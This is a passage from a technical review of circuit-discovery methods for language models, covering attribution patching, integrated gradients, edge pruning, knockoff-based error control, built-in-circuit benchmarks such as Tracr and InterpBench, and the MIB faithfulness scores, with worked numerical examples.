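with the gradient taken on the clean input. Suppose that an edge carries two numbers, (2, 1) on the clean input and (0, 1) on the corrupted one, and that the gradient is (0.5, 3). The change is (−2, 0), so the score is −2 · 0.5 + 0 · 3 = −1, and EAP predicts that patching the edge would lower the logit difference by 1. Syed and colleagues average over many pairs of inputs, rank the edges by absolute value and keep the top k, so here the user sets the size directly. They can't use KL divergence as the score, because it is at its minimum when nothing has been changed and all the gradients are therefore zero.

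EAP's estimate assumes that the score changes linearly as the signal moves from clean to corrupted, and often it doesn't. On a task in which a small model completes Python documentation, EAP's scores explained only 27% of the variance in the effects measured by real patching, and were on average about twice the measured effects. In the outlying cases that Syed and colleagues examined, the score changed steeply near the clean value and then flattened, so the gradient at the clean value overstated the total effect. An edge overestimated in this way can be included in the circuit even when its real effect is too small to justify it. Syed and colleagues recommend running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges, which did better on the Python task than EAP alone.

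EAP can also miss an edge that matters. Suppose the metric is L = min(e, 1), where e is the signal along the edge, so L rises with e up to 1 and then stays flat. If e is 3 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one, patching the edge lowers L from 1 to 0. But the gradient at e = 3 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of 0 and ranks it last.

EAP-IG, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of interpretability methods, credits to Hanna and colleagues, repairs this with integrated gradients, averaging the gradient over m points between the two inputs:

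score(e) = (e_corrupted − e_clean) · (1/m) Σⱼ ∂L/∂e at point j

In the example, the signal is below 1 for a third of the way from 3 to 0, so with many points the average gradient is 1/3. Multiplying this by the change of −3 gives −1, the true effect. Arad and colleagues distinguish EAP-IG-inputs, which moves the input embeddings in steps from one input to the other, from EAP-IG-activations, which does the same with activations inside the model. Both still produce a ranked list, and the user chooses k.

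### One threshold and two errors

A cutoff on such a list affects the two kinds of error in turn. Suppose a small network has 12 edges, five of which carry out the function. Their absolute scores are 0.90, 0.55, 0.30, 0.18 and 0.12. The seven irrelevant edges score 0.15, 0.08, 0.06, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. A method that keeps every edge at or above the threshold gives these results:

| Threshold | True edges kept | Irrelevant edges kept | Precision | Recall |
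|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 7 | 42% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 5 | 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 0.10 | 5 | 1 | 83% | 100% |
| 0.16 | 4 | 0 | 100% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 3 | 0 | 100% | 60% |
| 0.50 | 2 | 0 | 100% | 40% |

Raising the threshold to 0.10 removes only irrelevant edges. Once it passes 0.15, any further increase removes only true edges. No threshold keeps every true edge and removes every irrelevant one, because one irrelevant edge scores 0.15 and the weakest true edge scores only 0.12. A better ranking could fix that.

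Real scores show a similar pattern when the cutoff is strict. For IOI, Syed and colleagues found only six edges outside the reference circuit with scores beyond ±0.25. A cutoff there would admit only those six extra edges. However, the reference circuit has 1,041 edges, and the cutoff would exclude every one of them that scores closer to zero.

In ACDC, each removal changes the remaining effects, so raising τ doesn't simply cut more from the bottom of a fixed list. When Conmy and colleagues tried a range of thresholds, some produced circuits that were worse than another threshold's on at least one type of error and better on neither. Researchers also can't assume that a circuit size suited to one method will suit another. When Bayat Makou and colleagues cut EAP-IG's circuits to the sizes that ACDC had found, the circuits kept only 2–15% of the full model's accuracy in models with more than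 160 million parameters, compared with 79–99% for ACDC's circuits.

### Learning which edges to keep

Edge pruning treats the choice as an optimisation problem. Khadka describes it as learning a mask over the edges by gradient descent, separately for each task, and attributes it to Bhaskar and colleagues. In outline, each edge gets a number mₑ between 0 and 1 that blends its normal signal with the corrupted one:

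signal = mₑ · e_normal + (1 − mₑ) · e_corrupted

Training adjusts all the mask values together to minimise

D(G‖H) + λ · Σ mₑ

and at the end the method rounds each value to 0 or 1. The penalty λ sets the size, since every edge that stays has to reduce the divergence by enough to pay for itself. Conmy and colleagues used the same idea for whole components in a method called subnetwork probing, and tried penalties from 0.01 to 250 to get circuits of different sizes.

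Edge pruning trains the edges together, so it can keep different edges from ACDC, which tests them one at a time. Suppose the behaviour needs both of two edges, and removing either or both raises the divergence by 0.3. Keeping both adds 2λ to the loss and removing both adds 0.3, so edge pruning keeps them only while λ is below 0.15. ACDC would keep both at any threshold up to 0.3. If instead either edge is enough, keeping one adds only λ and gives the same output as keeping both. The loss is then lower with one edge for any positive λ, so edge pruning tends to omit redundant parts, as ACDC does.

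Khadka's MechRL sets a target for faithfulness rather than for circuit size. It uses reinforcement learning to train a policy that removes edges from GPT-2 small, rewarding each removal and heavily penalising the policy once faithfulness falls below the target. The policy starts from the 3,000 edges that EAP-IG ranks highest, so it can't recover a true edge that EAP-IG ranked lower. The target also doesn't determine the size by itself. On a task with simple logical inferences, the policy returned 1,175 edges without further training and 290 after brief training on the task. The smaller circuit was also more faithful (0.92 against 0.83 on Khadka's KL-based scale), so most of the 1,175 edges remained because the search had stopped too early.

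### Refinements from 2025

Arad and colleagues report that participants in the BlackboxNLP shared task, a public comparison of circuit-discovery methods, had to supply circuits at nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the network. In GPT-2 small, that would be about 32 to 16,000 edges. Participants therefore competed on which edges to include at each size.

Mondorf and colleagues combined the scores of several methods. One version averages each edge's scores from EAP and the two variants of EAP-IG, which worked better than taking the maximum or the minimum. Each rule makes different errors more likely. If three methods give an edge 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, the maximum is 0.9, so one high score is enough to include the edge. Under the minimum, 0.1, a single low score is enough to exclude it. The average is 0.37, so the edge is included only if few other edges score higher. A second version uses the scores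 from EAP-IG-inputs as the starting point for edge pruning, which then needs less training. A third averages the resulting scores with those from EAP and the two EAP-IG variants.

Nikankin and colleagues, working on the selection step, noticed that some edges have positive scores on some examples of a task and negative scores on others. A positive score means that the edge supports the right answer. They bootstrapped the scores by drawing many random samples from the training examples and recomputing each edge's score on every sample, then discarded the edges whose sign was inconsistent. This should remove edges that scored well by luck, but it may also remove real parts of the function that help with some sentences and hurt with others.

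Nikankin and colleagues' second change affects how negative edges are selected. Ranking edges by signed score puts those like the negative name movers' edges at the bottom, whereas ranking by absolute value may fill the circuit with them. The revised method reserves a fixed share of the places for the most positive edges and fills the rest by absolute value. In a circuit of 100 edges with a share of 60%, the 60 edges with the highest positive scores go in first, followed by the 40 remaining edges with the largest scores of either sign. The user must also choose the share.

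They also replaced greedy selection with integer linear programming. Such a program gives every edge a variable that is either 0 or 1, and finds the selection with the highest total score that satisfies a set of linear constraints, for example a limit on the number of edges and a requirement that they connect the input to the output. Suppose there is room for two edges and the candidates are these:

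- input → A scores 0.5, and A → output scores 0.4.
- input → B scores 0.9, and B → output scores 0.1.

The two highest-scoring edges run from the input to A and B, but neither reaches the output. A greedy search that starts at the output takes the path through A, which totals 0.9. The program compares complete selections and finds the path through B, which totals 1.0.

Brunello and colleagues scored entire paths from input to output rather than individual edges. An edge can belong to many paths, so ablating it disturbs all of them, whereas their method isolates the effect of a single path. Arad and colleagues found that no entry was best overall.

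### Bounding the share of errors

A user who sets k, τ or λ can't tell from the setting what share of the selected edges are wrong. Vu, Nguyen and Thai (2022), in *NeuCEPT*, tried to control that share directly. They searched each layer of image classifiers for the "critical" neurons behind a class such as "goldfish". The user specifies a precision, say 80%, and the procedure selects as many neurons as it can while keeping the expected share of false selections to 20% or less.

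Guaranteeing that a method selects the correct neurons requires a definition of "correct". Vu and colleagues use the Markov blanket of the output, which is the smallest set of neurons in a layer such that, once their activations are known, the layer's other neurons do not help predict the output.

To estimate the blanket they use knockoffs, a statistical method by Candès and colleagues. It creates an artificial copy of each neuron's activations that has the same correlations with the other neurons but carries no additional information about the output. It then measures the importance of the real neuron and of the copy, and takes the difference W. A critical neuron should clearly beat its copy. For an irrelevant one the comparison is a coin toss, so W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative values therefore indicates how many of the strongly positive ones are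 due to chance. With q as the permitted share of errors, the method chooses the smallest t for which

(1 + number of neurons with W ≤ −t) / (number of neurons with W ≥ t) ≤ q

and selects the neurons with W ≥ t. Suppose q is 0.2. At t = 0.2, 30 neurons are above t and 7 are below −t, which gives 8/30 = 0.27, too many. At t = 0.3 the numbers are 20 and 3, which gives 4/20 = 0.20. If no smaller t qualifies, the method selects those 20 neurons. The size of the answer thus depends on how well the data separate real neurons from copies, and with weak data the answer may be empty.

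Vu and colleagues guarantee precision but not recall. Ideally, they would find the output's Markov blanket in the last hidden layer, then the blanket of that set in the layer before, and so on back to the input, but this needs more data than they could collect. They prove that the output's own blanket in any layer lies within the ideal set for that layer, so if 80% of the selected neurons are in the output's blanket, at least 80% are in the ideal set. But if the ideal set has 50 neurons and the output's blanket has 20, even a perfect estimate of the blanket misses 30 neurons in the ideal set.

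The proof also rests on assumptions that a real network may not meet:

- The joint distribution of the activations is known. Vu and colleagues had to estimate it, and they rely on tests by Candès and colleagues in which a rough estimate rarely pushed the error rate above its limit but cost about a fifth of the power to detect real variables.
- The blanket is unique. If two neurons always have the same activation, either one makes the other uninformative, and there is no single right answer.
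- Each layer depends only on the layer before it. In a transformer, the output of a head stays in the residual stream for all later layers, so the assumption fails if the units are attention heads.

Even when all of this holds, the limit applies to the average over repeated samples, so any one selection can contain more errors. Vu and colleagues set the required precision between 0.90 and 0.98 for LeNet, a small network that recognises handwritten digits, but as low as 0.4 for a larger network trained on photographs, which allows 60% of the selected neurons to be wrong. To get more stable results, they ran the procedure 50 times, and in their main tests they used only the top 10 neurons for LeNet and the top 30 or 100 for the larger network. They again chose these list lengths by hand, and the guarantee doesn't automatically cover the shorter lists because it applies to the full list from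 a single run.

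## How well do methods recover a circuit that is known in advance?

The most direct way to count a method's errors is to run it on a network whose circuit is already known. Ordinary training does not produce such networks, so researchers build the circuit in, either by compiling a program into weights or by training a network with a penalty that confines the computation to components they chose beforehand.

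### Building a circuit into a network

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Operations that act on each token separately become MLP layers, and those that move information between positions become attention heads.

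One program compiled with Tracr computes, at every position, the share of tokens so far that are "x". For the input "x a c x", the outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The program marks each token with 1 if it is an "x" and 0 otherwise, then averages the marks up to each position. Tracr represents these operations as a graph and works out every value that each variable can take. It translates the marking step into an MLP and the averaging step into an attention head, which it places after the MLP because the head uses the MLP's output. Each variable gets separate dimensions in the residual stream. The architecture always pairs an attention layer with an MLP, which leaves an idle attention layer at the start and an idle MLP at the end. We therefore know for certain that the circuit includes the edge from the working MLP to the working head and excludes any edge from the idle attention layer.

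Compiled models look little like trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and they don't use overlapping directions to store more features than there are dimensions (superposition). Lindner and colleagues tried to make them denser by learning a projection that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The model that counts "x" still worked after they cut its stream from 14 dimensions to 6. A compressed sorting model was almost perfectly accurate too, but the original program no longer described it exactly. Its layer outputs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the originals, where 1 would mean the same direction. It also seemed to store each token's target position as a single number, whereas the compiled model had a separate dimension for every position.

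Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, instead used compiled programs as specifications for training new transformers. They assigned each step of the program to a head or MLP and trained with three penalties. The first was for wrong answers. The second was for any difference between the program's output and the transformer's when they applied activation patching to a variable in the program and to its assigned component. The third was for any change in the transformer's output when they patched an unassigned component.

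The third penalty is their addition to an earlier method, and a small example shows why it matters. Suppose a network should compute 3x + 2 and we assign the whole calculation to component A. After training, A could output 3x + 2, B could output x, and C could output −x, with the network outputting their sum. The answers are always right, and copying A's value from another input also gives the right result, because B and C cancel. But if x is 1 and B receives its value from an input where x is 4, the output rises from 5 to 8. B affects the output, so labelling it irrelevant would be wrong.

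InterpBench contains 86 models, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified version of IOI. Gupta and colleagues trained 16 of the program-based models until they passed both patching tests on all the validation data, then used them to compare methods.

### Scoring the edges

Each edge in these models is labelled as inside or outside the circuit. Gupta and colleagues ran each method at many thresholds or penalties, recorded the shares of circuit edges and other edges that it kept, and summarised the results as an AUROC. The models' training fixes which head does a job but not whether the head's query, key or value input carries the information, so Gupta and colleagues merged the three inputs before scoring. A method that finds only the query input therefore gets credit for the whole head.

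ACDC and EAP-IG did best on the 16 models, with no statistically significant difference between them. Plain EAP did much worse: a randomly chosen EAP-IG score is higher than a randomly chosen EAP score about 89% of the time. ACDC also clearly beat subnetwork probing, although Conmy and colleagues had earlier found little difference between the two in a comparison that relied largely on hand-made reference circuits.

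Mueller and colleagues trained another model of this kind for their benchmark, with six layers, four heads per layer and a simplified IOI circuit. They report the results as AUROC over edges in a column headed "InterpBench", which Arad and colleagues reproduce for the BlackboxNLP shared task. For comparison, the last column below gives Mueller and colleagues' results for IOI in GPT-2 small, measured as the average distance between a circuit's faithfulness and 1 over many circuit sizes.

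| Method | AUROC, built-in circuit (higher is better) | Distance, GPT-2 small (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Patching each edge separately | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| EAP, values from corrupted input | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP, learned constant values | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| EAP, average values | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |

The two columns rank the methods very differently. EAP with average values has the second-highest AUROC, but its circuits are about ten times as far from GPT-2's behaviour as those of EAP with corrupted values. This is partly because the GPT-2 test fills in corrupted values outside the circuit, which, as Mueller and colleagues note, favours methods that did the same during the search. AUROC doesn't give those methods this advantage, because it compares the ranking with the labels without running the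 circuit.

Patching each edge separately measures the effects that EAP only estimates, yet it ranks an irrelevant edge above a true one 72% of the time. Mueller and colleagues point out that they had to use fewer examples because this method is slow, and that the effects of single edges may not predict what happens when many are ablated together. Either problem could make the ranking uninformative, but an uninformative ranking would make this error about half the time, so neither readily explains a result so much worse than chance.

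### Why EAP-IG-inputs falls behind

EAP-IG-inputs was meant to improve on EAP, but it scores lower than every version of EAP on the built-in circuit. On real models it usually does better than EAP, though the margin depends on the measure. Arad and colleagues report results for 11 combinations of model and task. EAP-IG-inputs beats EAP in all 11 on average faithfulness, which is higher for circuits that raise the preference for the right answer. On Qwen-2.5's IOI circuits, for example, it scores 1.63 against 0.26 for EAP with corrupted values. On distance from the model's own behaviour, it beats that version of EAP in four cases, ties in four and loses in three.

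Chance may explain some of the reversal. With the same corrupted values, EAP leads by only 0.02, on a single model. Random scores should average 0.5 but came out at 0.44, so a 0.02 lead is weak evidence that EAP is better.

The blended inputs in EAP-IG-inputs could also cause scoring errors, because they correspond to no real sentence. Gupta and colleagues warn that their training, which keeps unassigned components from affecting the output on task inputs, may not do so on other inputs. An edge from a circuit component into an unassigned one could therefore have a gradient on blended inputs but not on real sentences, and EAP-IG-inputs would then score it too highly. EAP-IG-activations blends the activations of one layer at a time, so it may disturb the network less. Comparing the gradients into unassigned components on real and blended inputs would test this explanation.

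EAP-IG's strong result on Gupta and colleagues' 16 models may be consistent with the column. Gupta and colleagues may have used the activations variant, since they credit the method to Marks and colleagues, whom Mueller and colleagues cite for that variant. If so, EAP-IG-activations did well in both comparisons.

Plain EAP may have done poorly on the 16 models because of the score it used. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in these models, possibly because they had trained them to perfection. For classification tasks they used cross-entropy, a loss that penalises low probability on the right answer. Its gradient with respect to the right answer's logit is p − 1, where p is the probability of that answer, so at p = 0.999 the gradient is −0.001. EAP multiplies each change in signal by a gradient that has passed through this step. The logit difference, Mueller and colleagues' usual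 score, has a gradient of 1 with respect to the same logit however confident the model is.

### How rarity changes the result

As with residues, the number of false edges behind an AUROC depends on the size of the network. GPT-2 small's total follows from its structure. Before layer l, counting from 0, 1 + 13l sources have written to the residual stream: the embeddings, and 12 heads and an MLP for each earlier layer. The layer's 12 heads have three inputs each, so 36(1 + 13l) edges lead into them. The MLP also reads from the heads in its own layer, which gives 13 + 13l edges, and the final output reads from all 157 sources. Over 12 layers the sum is

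31,320 + 1,014 + 157 = 32,491 edges,

which agrees with Khadka's rough figure of 32,000.

Suppose a method has a recall of 80% and a specificity of 92.5%, as in the earlier example of a 330-residue protein. The table applies these rates to three targets: that protein's site, the hand-made IOI reference circuit of 1,041 edges, and a hypothetical circuit of 235 edges.

| Target | True units selected | Irrelevant units selected | Precision |
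|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 330 residues | 8 | 24 | 25% |
| 1,041 of 32,491 edges | 833 | 2,359 | 26% |
| 235 of 32,491 edges | 188 | 2,419 | 7% |

The IOI reference circuit takes up about the same share of GPT-2 small as the site does of the protein, so precision is about the same. With the smaller circuit, about 13 of every 14 selected edges are wrong. For half of the selected edges to be correct at the same recall, the method could wrongly select at most 188 of the 32,256 irrelevant edges, which requires a specificity of 99.4%.

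High AUROCs from the literature need the same conversion into edge counts. In their tests of PAHQ, Wang and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.98 for standard ACDC on IOI, measured against the hand-made reference. At that score, about 2% of the irrelevant edges would outrank an average true edge, or around 630 edges in GPT-2 small. Mueller and colleagues' built-in IOI model has only about 1,100 edges by the same count, so a specificity of 92.5% there would mean at most about 80 false edges. The same specificity on GPT-2 small would leave a researcher with thousands to check.

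### Overlap and faithfulness

A circuit can contain nearly all of a reference circuit's components and still fail at the task. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), Hanna and colleagues found that the smallest EAP circuit containing at least 90% of the components in the hand-made IOI circuit had a faithfulness of 0%. The corresponding circuit for the greater-than task reached 51%.

Omitting a single edge can reduce faithfulness to 0 when a computation runs in sequence. Suppose ten edges form a chain and must all pass on the signal. A circuit with nine of them has a recall of 90% and a precision of 100%, but the signal never arrives, so its faithfulness is 0. A circuit with all ten and 90 irrelevant edges has a precision of only 10% but can be perfectly faithful, because the extra edges carry the same signals as in the full model. If the ten edges instead ran in parallel and each supplied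 a tenth of the effect, losing one would remove only 10% of it. The effect of an omission therefore depends on where it occurs, which a count of shared parts doesn't measure. Counting shared components is even less informative than counting shared edges, since a circuit can contain two heads without the edge that connects them.

Extra edges aren't always harmless, since some, like those of the negative name movers, work against the right answer.

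A circuit can overlap more with the reference and still be less faithful, even when the comparison covers edges as well as components. Hanna and colleagues used the circuit found by activation patching as the reference for subject–verb agreement. At around 250 edges, EAP's circuit overlapped with it more than EAP-IG's did, in both components and edges. Yet EAP's circuit was quite unfaithful, while those from EAP-IG and activation patching performed well.

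Even a perfect match with a built-in circuit doesn't guarantee good performance under ablation. When Gupta and colleagues replaced everything outside the built-in circuits with average values, accuracy fell below 65% in four of the 16 models. One of the four, which outputs a fraction, had zero accuracy with an allowed error of 0.05 but 84% with an allowed error of 0.25, so it was usually close to the right answer. Components outside the circuit can still contribute a constant to the output, and replacing many of them at once can push the network into states that never occurred in training.

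### Do built-in circuits resemble learned ones?

In some respects InterpBench models are much closer to ordinary networks than compiled models are. On one task, Gupta and colleagues measured the KL divergence between each model's weight distribution and that of a normally trained network, and found 0.16 for the InterpBench model and 6.87 for the Tracr model. They also removed the components that ACDC rejected at different thresholds and recorded how accuracy changed. Averaged over five tasks, the correlation between these changes and those in normally trained networks was 0.80 for InterpBench models, 0.57 for Tracr models, and 0.86 for models trained without the penalty on unassigned components. Gupta and colleagues consider the difference between 0.80 and 0.86 too small to support a conclusion. If it is real, confining the computation to assigned components, which is how the circuit comes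 to be known in advance, also makes the network somewhat less natural.

Swapping activations distinguishes circuit components from the rest much more clearly in the InterpBench version of IOI than in GPT-2 small. In InterpBench, replacing a circuit component's activation with one from another input typically changed the answer 99% of the time, while replacing one outside the circuit almost never did. Gupta and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-2 small, using the hand-made circuit as the reference. Excluding the first MLP layer, the median effect was 1.4% for components inside the circuit and 0.8% for those outside, and some outside had larger effects than some inside. The first MLP layer changed the answer 99.9% of the time, but it is unclear from the reference whether that layer belongs to the circuit. Almost any threshold would separate the two groups in InterpBench, so a method's success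 there is weak evidence that it can separate them in GPT-2.

Each InterpBench model also performs only one task, while a language model's components can serve many. Lindner and colleagues therefore describe tests on compiled models as a minimum bar. Gupta and colleagues go further and argue that a method which fails on their small models won't give faithful results on the most capable language models. Plain EAP is a counterexample to a general version of that argument, because it did badly on the 16 small models but its circuits for IOI in GPT-2 small come within 0.03 of the full model's behaviour on average. A method can fail on a built-in circuit because of how the researchers trained the network or because of the score they gave the method.

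Planting a memory in an existing language model avoids some of these differences. In the test designed by Chang and colleagues, the experimenter trains only a few chosen weights on a new text until the model has memorised it, then checks whether a method can find those weights. The rest of the network keeps what it learned from ordinary data. But the experimenter knows only which weights were changed, and the model also needs unchanged weights to recite the text, such as those that recognise its opening words. If a method selects these, the test counts them as errors.

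## How is a circuit scored when the true one is unknown?

Without a built-in circuit to compare with, researchers usually judge a method by the faithfulness of the circuits it finds. A single faithfulness value is hard to interpret because it depends on the circuit's size as well as its contents. If one method finds a 300-edge circuit with a faithfulness of 0.8 and another finds a 900-edge circuit with a faithfulness of 0.9, the larger circuit may be more faithful only because it includes more of the network. Mueller and colleagues therefore designed the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), the basis of the 2025 shared task, to measure faithfulness at many sizes.

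### Two areas from one curve

Let Cₖ be the circuit that a method builds when it may keep a share k of the network's edges. Its faithfulness f, plotted against k, gives a curve that starts at 0, where the circuit is empty, and ends at 1, where the circuit is the whole model. MIB summarises the curve by two areas:

CPR = ∫ f(Cₖ) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

with both integrals running from k = 0 to k = 1. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and the horizontal line at 1. It is 0 if circuits of every size prefer the right answer exactly as strongly as the model does. Mueller and colleagues recommend CPR for finding components that help with a task. They recommend CMD for explaining everything the model does, including whatever makes it perform worse.

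Suppose two methods produce circuits with these faithfulness values:

| Share of edges kept | 0% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Method B | 0 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1 |

Each area is a sum over three intervals, with the width of the interval multiplied by the average height at its two ends. For Method A,

CPR = 0.2 · 0.40 + 0.3 · 0.85 + 0.5 · 0.95 = 0.81

CMD = 0.2 · 0.60 + 0.3 · 0.15 + 0.5 · 0.05 = 0.19

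and for Method B,

CPR = 0.2 · 0.50 + 0.3 · 1.30 + 0.5 · 1.30 = 1.14

CMD = 0.2 · 0.50 + 0.3 · 0.30 + 0.5 · 0.30 = 0.34

Method B has the better CPR and Method A the better CMD. B's half-size circuit might, for example, contain the name movers but omit the negative name movers that counteract them. It would then perform the task better than the model does, which makes it a less accurate description of the model. A's curve never rises above 1, so its two scores add up to 1 and carry the same information. The two scores can rank a pair of methods differently only if at least one method's curve rises above 1.

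MIB measures faithfulness at nine circuit sizes (0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the network) and adds the whole model as a tenth point. Because these points are unevenly spaced, they have very different weights in the sum. The 50% circuit accounts for 0.40 of the total, while the four circuits of 1% or less together account for 0.014. A method would have a CMD of only 0.03 even if its circuits recovered nothing up to 2%, which is about 650 edges in GPT-2 small, as long as they matched the model perfectly from 5% upwards. Several methods score 0.03 on IOI in GPT-2 small. CPR and CMD are therefore poor measures of whether a method can produce a short list of edges that works, which is what most circuit researchers want.

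The weights also explain the scores of random circuits. If circuits recover nothing at any of the nine sizes, only the interval from 50% to 100% adds to the area under the curve, giving a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75. Mueller and colleagues gave every edge a random score and found CPRs between 0.25 and 0.32 and CMDs between 0.68 and 0.75. A CPR of 0.26 therefore means that a method did no better than chance, not that it recovered a quarter of the behaviour.

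### One scale for heads, neurons and edges

Some methods select edges, while others select whole components or single dimensions of a component's output. To compare their sizes, Mueller and colleagues use a weighted edge count:

|C| = Σ (dimensions of u in the circuit) / (all dimensions of u)

where the sum runs over the circuit's edges and u is the component from which the edge starts. Selecting a complete component costs as much as selecting all its outgoing edges. Selecting one of its d dimensions costs 1/d of that.

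A head in the first layer of GPT-2 small has 409 outgoing edges, because it feeds every later head and MLP. That is 1.3% of all 32,491 edges, so a single first-layer head is too large for the four smallest circuits. A head in the last layer has only two outgoing edges, one to that layer's MLP and one to the final output. One of the 768 dimensions of a first-layer head's output counts as 409/768 of an edge, or about half. Mueller and colleagues therefore ran their node-based version of attribution patching on single dimensions, but the circuits it found for IOI in GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1 were hardly better than random ones on CPR.

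### Results on real models in 2025

The next table gives CPR followed by CMD for five combinations of model and task. Most values are from Arad and colleagues, but the random CPRs are from Mueller and colleagues. MCQA contains multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, which is stated in the prompt, and ARC-Easy contains school science questions. A dash means the team submitted no circuits.

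| Method | GPT-2 small, IOI | Qwen-2.5, IOI | Qwen-2.5, MCQA | Llama-3.1, MCQA | Llama-3.1, ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.25 / 0.75 | 0.28 / 0.72 | 0.27 / 0.73 | 0.26 / 0.74 | 0.26 / 0.74 |
| EAP, corrupted values | 1.20 / 0.03 | 0.26 / 0.15 | 0.85 / 0.07 | 1.00 / 0.09 | 0.80 / 0.11 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 1.85 / 0.03 | 1.63 / 0.02 | 1.16 / 0.08 | 1.05 / 0.14 | 1.04 / 0.11 |
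| EAP-IG-activations | 1.82 / 0.03 | 1.63 / 0.01 | 0.77 / 0.05 | 0.79 / 0.13 | 0.71 / 0.30 |
| Mondorf and colleagues' hybrid ensemble | 2.43 / 0.03 | 1.88 / 0.02 | 1.19 / 0.04 | – | – |
| Nikankin and colleagues' edge selection | 1.89 / 0.02 | 1.71 / 0.01 | 1.04 / 0.08 | 1.22 / 0.45 | – |

The hybrid ensemble, which averages the scores of four methods, has the highest CPR in the table on all three model-task combinations the team submitted it for. Nikankin and colleagues' method, which selects edges with stable signs, has the lowest CMD on GPT-2 small and ties for the lowest on IOI in Qwen, but its CMD on MCQA in Llama is the worst in the table apart from the random baseline. Results also vary widely between models on the same task. On IOI, Brunello and colleagues' method, which scores whole paths, has a CPR of 2.24 and a CMD of 0.02 in GPT-2 small, but a CPR of 0.35 and a CMD of 0.57 in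 Qwen.

Many of the differences in CMD are too small to rank the methods. The MCQA scores come from only 50 test questions. Mueller and colleagues had earlier measured a CMD of 0.13 for EAP-IG-inputs on Qwen's MCQA, while the shared task reports 0.08. Since the same method's score differed by 0.05 between two evaluations, the ensemble's lead of 0.01 over EAP-IG-activations is no evidence that it is better. All of these methods beat random scores by a much larger margin, except for EAP's CPR on Qwen's IOI, which is no better than random.

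A method's CPR and CMD usually describe different circuits. On IOI in Gemma-2, Arad and colleagues give EAP-IG-inputs a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04. No single set of circuits could have both, because a curve with an average height of 3.20 must be at least 2.20 away from 1 on average. Mueller and colleagues fill the circuits with the highest-scoring edges for CPR and with the edges of largest absolute score for CMD. Suppose three edges score 0.9, 0.5 and −0.8 and there is room for two. The CPR circuit gets the edges with 0.9 and 0.5, and the CMD circuit gets those with 0.9 and −0.8. A method that does well on both measures has edge scores that are useful for two purposes, but it has not necessarily found one circuit that serves both.

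A CPR of 3.20 also means that the circuits describe Gemma poorly. The whole model contributes a fixed 0.25 to the score, so the other nine circuits must have an average faithfulness of about 3.9, again weighted by size. On average, they favour the right name almost four times as strongly as the model does. Such circuits show which edges raise the score of the right answer and leave out those that lower it.

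One method can therefore lead on CPR and another on CMD. For MCQA in Gemma-2, Mueller and colleagues found the highest CPR, 2.03, with the node-based version of attribution patching with integrated gradients, which had a CMD of 0.23. EAP-IG-inputs had a lower CPR of 1.55 but a CMD of only 0.02. The node-based method found components that strongly favour the right answer but didn't reproduce the balance between helpful and harmful ones.

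Uniform gradient sampling, a method by Li and Janson, learns which edges to keep by minimising the divergence from the model's output, so its training doesn't reward overshooting the model. On IOI in GPT-2 small and Qwen, its CPRs were 0.96 and 0.98, about half those of EAP-IG-inputs, but both methods had a CMD of 0.03 on both models. A method whose circuits matched the model perfectly at every size would have a CPR of 1, so a method with a lower CPR than another can represent the model more accurately.

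### Faithfulness on a single question

Faithfulness is a ratio, and it becomes unstable when the model's scores on the clean and corrupted inputs are close together. On tasks like IOI, averaging over many sentences largely avoids this. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) looked for circuits behind the answer to a single question, where there is nothing to average. They took questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and scored a small Llama model by the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the wrong ones.

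On one question about marketing, the model scored −0.04 on the clean question and −0.16 on the corrupted one, and a circuit of 5,000 edges scored 0.10. Its faithfulness is (0.10 + 0.16) / (−0.04 + 0.16), or about 2.2. The circuit chooses differently from the model, yet the ratio suggests that it recovered the behaviour twice over. On another question the faithfulness was −1.57. Wu and Barez propose a bounded score, which they derive from CMD:

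NDF = 1 − min(|m(N) − m(C)| / |m(N) − m(N′)|, 1)

where m(N) and m(N′) are the model's scores on the clean and corrupted question and m(C) is the circuit's score. In the marketing example the circuit is 0.14 away from the model, which is more than the 0.12 between the model's own two scores, so NDF is 0. The bound has a cost, since a circuit that just misses and one that is completely wrong both get 0.

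Their experiments also cover small circuits, which have almost no weight in MIB. For IOI in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG found a circuit with 1,000 edges, 3% of the total, that recovered roughly 65% of the model's performance. For single questions on astronomy, EAP-IG needed about 100,000 edges, 26% of the network, before its circuits did better than randomly chosen edges. When Wu and Barez sampled several candidate circuits for each question, they found some with only 1.3% of the edges that recovered about 60% of performance on MMLU questions on average. This suggests that EAP-IG's circuits were broad largely because of how it ranked edges, rather than because answering such questions takes a large part of the model.

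### The choice of ablation

In 2024, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders argued in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that a faithfulness score depends on how the researcher ablates the rest of the model as well as on the circuit, and that seemingly minor changes to the procedure can alter the score considerably. Mueller and colleagues draw on that work when they say that the corrupted input largely defines the task. If the corrupted sentence replaces a name with a random one, the circuit has to prefer the right name to a random one, which is a different task from producing the right name.

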